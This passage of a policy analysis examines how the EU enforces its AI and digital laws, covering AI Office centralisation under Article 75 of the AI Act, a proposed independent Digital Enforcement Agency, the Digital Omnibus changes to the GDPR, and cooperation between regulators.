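A national authority that suspects the company's chatbot of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must set out the facts, the rules the company may have broken and the reasons for suspicion. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying that it intends to use its powers or explaining why it won't.

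A positive reply starts the work, but Article 75 sets no deadline for finishing a case. If a case took as long as the Commission's median DSA case, the result would come about two years after the request. The national authority must also send the request through its country's single contact point, which many countries were late in naming.

The value of the right to ask depends on how often the Office agrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Office catches half of all harms by itself and national authorities notice half of the rest, or 25% of the total. If national authorities could act alone, the two levels together would deal with 75% of harms. If they can only ask the Office to act, and it agrees half the time, the figure is 62.5%. If the Office always agreed, asking would work as well as acting alone, apart from the delay.

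So the AI Office is a single point of failure for the AI Act, although data protection and consumer authorities can still act against the chatbot under their own laws. Those laws are a good backup against misuse of data and misleading claims, but they barely address dangerous capabilities.

MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* reports that several member states, including Italy and Germany, opposed this centralisation because they thought it would undermine their national regulators. Italy's record gives the objection some weight, since its authorities were the first in Europe to act on ChatGPT and Replika. But they acted under the GDPR, and Article 75 doesn't remove their power to do so.

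The European Parliament nevertheless approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

Enforcement by the AI Office would not guarantee independence, because the Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals. Leaving enforcement with the member states would not guarantee it either. Verfassungsblog's *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy* (2025) points out that EU law requires "complete independence" of data protection authorities but sets no similar standard for the national authorities that enforce the AI Act.

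### An enforcement agency outside the Commission

Zenner and Koomen propose moving enforcement from the Commission to a Digital Enforcement Agency, which would be created by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, a body that manages EU spending programmes. The new agency would investigate and fine the largest companies under the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA. It could also take over a cross-border GDPR case, but only if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had failed.

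Their main argument is that a foreign government gains nothing by threatening the Commission over a fine that the Commission can't stop. They say the Commission delayed DMA decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. They also cite reports that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally delayed a fine on Google in early 2026. As we saw earlier, political pressure can't explain most of the delay in DSA cases, so an independent agency might make bolder decisions but not much faster ones.

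To speed up cases, Zenner and Koomen would set a deadline for each stage. If the agency missed one, an oversight board would hear about it, and an appeal board could eventually set a binding date. The DSA has nothing like this for its investigations.

They estimate that the agency would need 450 to 500 staff to supervise 20 to 24 companies. About 350 would come from the Commission's existing teams and the rest from national authorities, civil society and industry. Companies would pay part of the cost through fees, so that politicians couldn't underfund the agency.

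The proposal has two weaknesses for safety. The Commission would still decide which services count as very large and which models have systemic risk, so the agency would not have shortened the ten months it took to designate ChatGPT. The proposal would also replace one single point of failure with another. An agency with weak leadership could neglect the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA at once, and national authorities would have even less power to step in.

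EU agencies also face legal limits. In its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they may not exercise broad political discretion. In a 2014 case about the EU's financial markets regulator, the court allowed agencies some discretion within precise limits, and in 2024 the EU created an anti-money-laundering authority that can penalise companies directly. These are useful precedents, but judging whether a chatbot's risks are "systemic" may take more discretion than checking a bank's records.

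Such an agency is unlikely to be created soon. Zenner and Koomen want to tie it to the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, but the paper's views are personal.

### Letting one law give way to another

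Ranking the laws would keep them all but determine which one applies where they overlap. A company would then do the compliance work once, and its staff could spend more time on the product. But the law that applies may not cover part of the danger.

In banking, a specialised law on the resilience of computer systems partly replaces the EU's general cybersecurity rules. Graux and colleagues suggest considering a similar arrangement for companies that use AI in heavily regulated industries.

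The 2026 amendments already do some of this for AI in physical products. Makers of machinery with AI need to follow only the machinery safety rules, which must give equivalent protection. For other products with their own safety laws, the Commission may lift particular AI Act duties where the product law protects people equally well.

Suppose a company makes a hospital robot, and medical device law already requires it to test the robot's software. The Commission could then drop the matching test under the AI Act. If medical device law did not require a check for biased results, the AI Act's duty to do one would have to stay. This seems a sensible way to rank laws, because someone compares the protection each law gives before removing a duty.

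For chatbots in designated services, recital 118 presumes that a DSA assessment satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties and leaves the comparison between them for later. Lawmakers could instead have the AI Office list in advance which AI Act duties a DSA assessment can satisfy, which would keep most of the savings and remove much of the danger. The list should not include evaluating whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

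American politicians have proposed a blunter ranking, in which the federal government overrides the states. In May 2025, a committee of the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their own AI laws. The House passed it as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

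Supporters of the ban want to spare companies from following fifty sets of rules, which is a real burden, especially for small companies. But Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws, so the ban would have left some risks unregulated, which Gersen calls underlap. Article 75 is much safer in this respect because it changes who enforces the AI Act but leaves the Act's duties in force.

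### Simplifying the rules

Graux and colleagues offer the European Parliament recommendations on three timescales. Because the AI Act is so new, they describe the recommendations as reflections for future policy rather than suggestions for immediate action.

Authorities can coordinate without changing the law. They should issue joint guidance and standard templates so that a company can assess an AI system once and use the result under both the GDPR and the AI Act. This would save work, but both authorities would miss any risk that the company left out of the shared document. A good template would therefore record the basic facts about the system once and keep separate questions for each law.

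One idea, which would require small changes to the law, is to exempt standard uses of AI from some duties. If 500 employers use the same tool to screen job applications in the same way, each may have to do much the same compliance work. Under an exemption, they could follow a fixed set of precautions instead. The exemption is worthwhile if someone has tested the precautions, but an error in them would affect all 500 employers at once.

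Another proposal would link models with systemic risk to "gatekeepers" under the DMA. Companies normally become gatekeepers because of their size, with thresholds that include a turnover of €7.5 billion in the European Economic Area. If such thresholds applied to AI models, a start-up with 50 employees could release a model that helps people make biological weapons and avoid the duties meant for that danger. Graux and colleagues note that the present threshold, based on computing power, also has problems, because developers such as DeepSeek claim to train strong models cheaply. These problems are a reason to test what models can do, whatever the size of the company.

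Looking about twenty years ahead, Graux and colleagues imagine an EU with no separate AI Act. General laws would cover all digital products, each country would ideally have a single digital regulator, and an EU-level opinion would replace any national guidance that contradicted it.

A company would then get one answer to a question such as whether a model contains personal data, on which Hamburg's data protection authority and the EDPB have disagreed. But if the EU-level answer were wrong, no national authority could follow a better one. Graux and colleagues admit that the approach is naive in the short or even medium term, and no country has tried it at this scale.

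### How much protection simplification removes

In January 2026, commenting on the Commission's plan to amend the AI Act, the EDPB and EDPS warned that simplification "must not" lower the protection of fundamental rights. The plan has since become law.

The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register AI systems that fall in a high-risk category but that the companies consider low-risk. The EDPB and EDPS replied that this would encourage companies to claim the exemption to avoid public scrutiny. Lawmakers shortened the form but kept the registration duty, so outsiders can still see which companies have exempted themselves.

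The two bodies were also concerned about postponing the high-risk rules, but lawmakers postponed them, by 16 months for stand-alone systems. People whom an AI tool unfairly rejects for a job or a loan will have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law for longer. The delay is easier to defend if the authorities weren't ready, because rules may protect few people when nobody can check compliance.

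### The Digital Omnibus on data

The more important proposal is a separate one to amend the GDPR, which the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It is not yet law. The Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* reports the Commission's argument that the proposal would group the data rules into two main laws and cut costs while keeping the same standard of protection.

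The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make AI training easier. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would maintain "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

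The Parliament is more divided. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart in early October. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy. A final law is very unlikely before 2027.

Critics attack the proposal from opposite sides. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed an early Council draft for removing several of the most dangerous changes, but said rejecting the whole proposal would still be safest. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was cutting the binding text and expanding the recitals, leaving regulators more to interpret. If both criticisms are right, the reform could weaken some protections and still leave companies unsure what the law requires.

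The rule on AI training matters most for chatbots. A clear legal basis might have shortened Meta's training pause, but Meta added safeguards during it because authorities could still object to the training. If the final law permits training without requiring such safeguards, authorities will lose much of their power to ask for them. Ströbele Romero reports that campaign groups call the new rule a "blanket permission". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, concludes that the member states' position often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

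Weakening the GDPR would also do damage beyond data protection, because authorities use it as a backup for other laws. Italy used it to get an age gate on ChatGPT and to suspend Replika, and neither case was only about privacy. A change that looks minor for data protection could remove the quickest way to stop a dangerous chatbot.

The Commission proposed the changes without first carrying out a full impact assessment, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The page also describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the proposal to weaken workers' data rights. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon finds a small number of provisions that simplify the law and a larger number that would work against the Commission's own aims. Lawmakers could pass the provisions that simplify the law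 and reject the rest.

### Getting the authorities to talk to each other

Coordination leaves every authority's powers in place and needs the least legal change.

The EDPS has pushed for coordination between regulators the longest. It started the first Digital Clearinghouse, a forum for digital regulators, almost ten years ago and now wants a stronger one. *Key elements of the EDPS concept note 'Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0'* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) describes a forum with a permanent secretariat and a secure way to exchange information. Regulators would join only the discussions that concern them, and no single body would control the agenda.

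The clearinghouse could help with the fitness assistant. If the Spanish authority told the forum about the fasting plans, the AI Office could check the company's own chatbot and authorities elsewhere could check shops in their own countries, without waiting for fifteen countries to find the same fault.

Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the forum would not be enough by itself, because authorities often have no legal basis for sharing information about their cases. The forum first met in January 2026 but still has no legal basis.

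The DMA High Level Group, an existing group of regulators, has made less progress. In its joint paper on AI, the group warns that authorities could enforce too much or too little if they interpret the laws differently. It notes, for example, that the DMA is meant to make large companies share more information, while the GDPR is meant to limit the personal data that anyone uses. The paper doesn't specify how to settle such a case or which authority should go first. It ends with a suggestion that the group "explore possible mechanisms" for cooperation.

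Zenner and Koomen propose a more formal EU body modelled on the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The British forum brings together Ofcom, the ICO, the competition authority and the financial regulator. The EU version would include the existing boards for data protection, digital services and AI. The Commission would chair it without a vote, and the EDPS would run its secretariat. The EU body could start in 2027.

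There is little evidence that the British forum works, though Zenner and Koomen want the EU to copy it. They call it successful and point out that it publishes a yearly plan of joint priorities. They also say its research on quantum computing directly influenced recommendations for regulating the technology. The forum's 2026–27 plan covers AI agents. This work is useful, but it doesn't show that the forum prevented any harm or sped up any case.

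The Grok investigations would be a better test. Ofcom and the ICO both belong to the forum and opened cases three weeks apart under different laws. Researchers could ask whether the forum helped the two regulators divide the work, and whether either waited for the other.

The main danger of coordination is delay, as the late joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR show. If authorities had to agree before every investigation, children could keep using a chatbot that any one authority could have stopped sooner. A forum should let authorities act first and coordinate afterwards in urgent cases. It should also set a deadline after which an authority may proceed if the others have not responded.

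Putting regulators in one institution doesn't remove the need to coordinate them. According to Zenner and Koomen, the AI Office has struggled to work with the DSA and DMA teams on shared problems such as deepfakes, although they all belong to the Commission.

### Using the powers that already exist

Many critics think the EU should stop rewriting its laws and enforce them. Each reform takes up officials' time and gives companies a reason to wait for the next version. Zenner and Koomen, who want large reforms, say that "chaotic deregulation has merely superseded chaotic regulation" and that enforcement has been overlooked throughout.

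Much of the record supports this argument. The Commission already had the power to make X assess Grok, and to impose interim measures on TikTok's "For You" feed if it could show urgency. A new law would not have made it use either power. Slow courts would also delay the enforcement of a new law as much as that of an existing one. Zenner and Koomen, who note that Google's appeals in its shopping search case took more than seven years, propose a specialised digital chamber at the EU's General Court.

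But enforcing existing law can't solve every problem. To tell which problems need a new law, we can ask whether a well-staffed authority that wanted to act would still be unable to. An authority could already act on X's missing risk assessment. It could only partly address a companion app with 3 million users, because no current law clearly requires the app's maker to look for emotional harm before launch. Enforcement also can't fully help an AI Office that can't use the findings of a DSA audit, or researchers who can't legally test whether a model produces child abuse imagery.

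Regulators also need staff to use new powers. Zenner and Koomen cite a 76% staff shortfall in the Commission's DMA supervision, and the Digital Fairness Act would give the Commission more cases. The AI Act now lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision from companies that break the rules, but the Office receives that money only after it finds a violation, so it can't use it to pay the first investigators.
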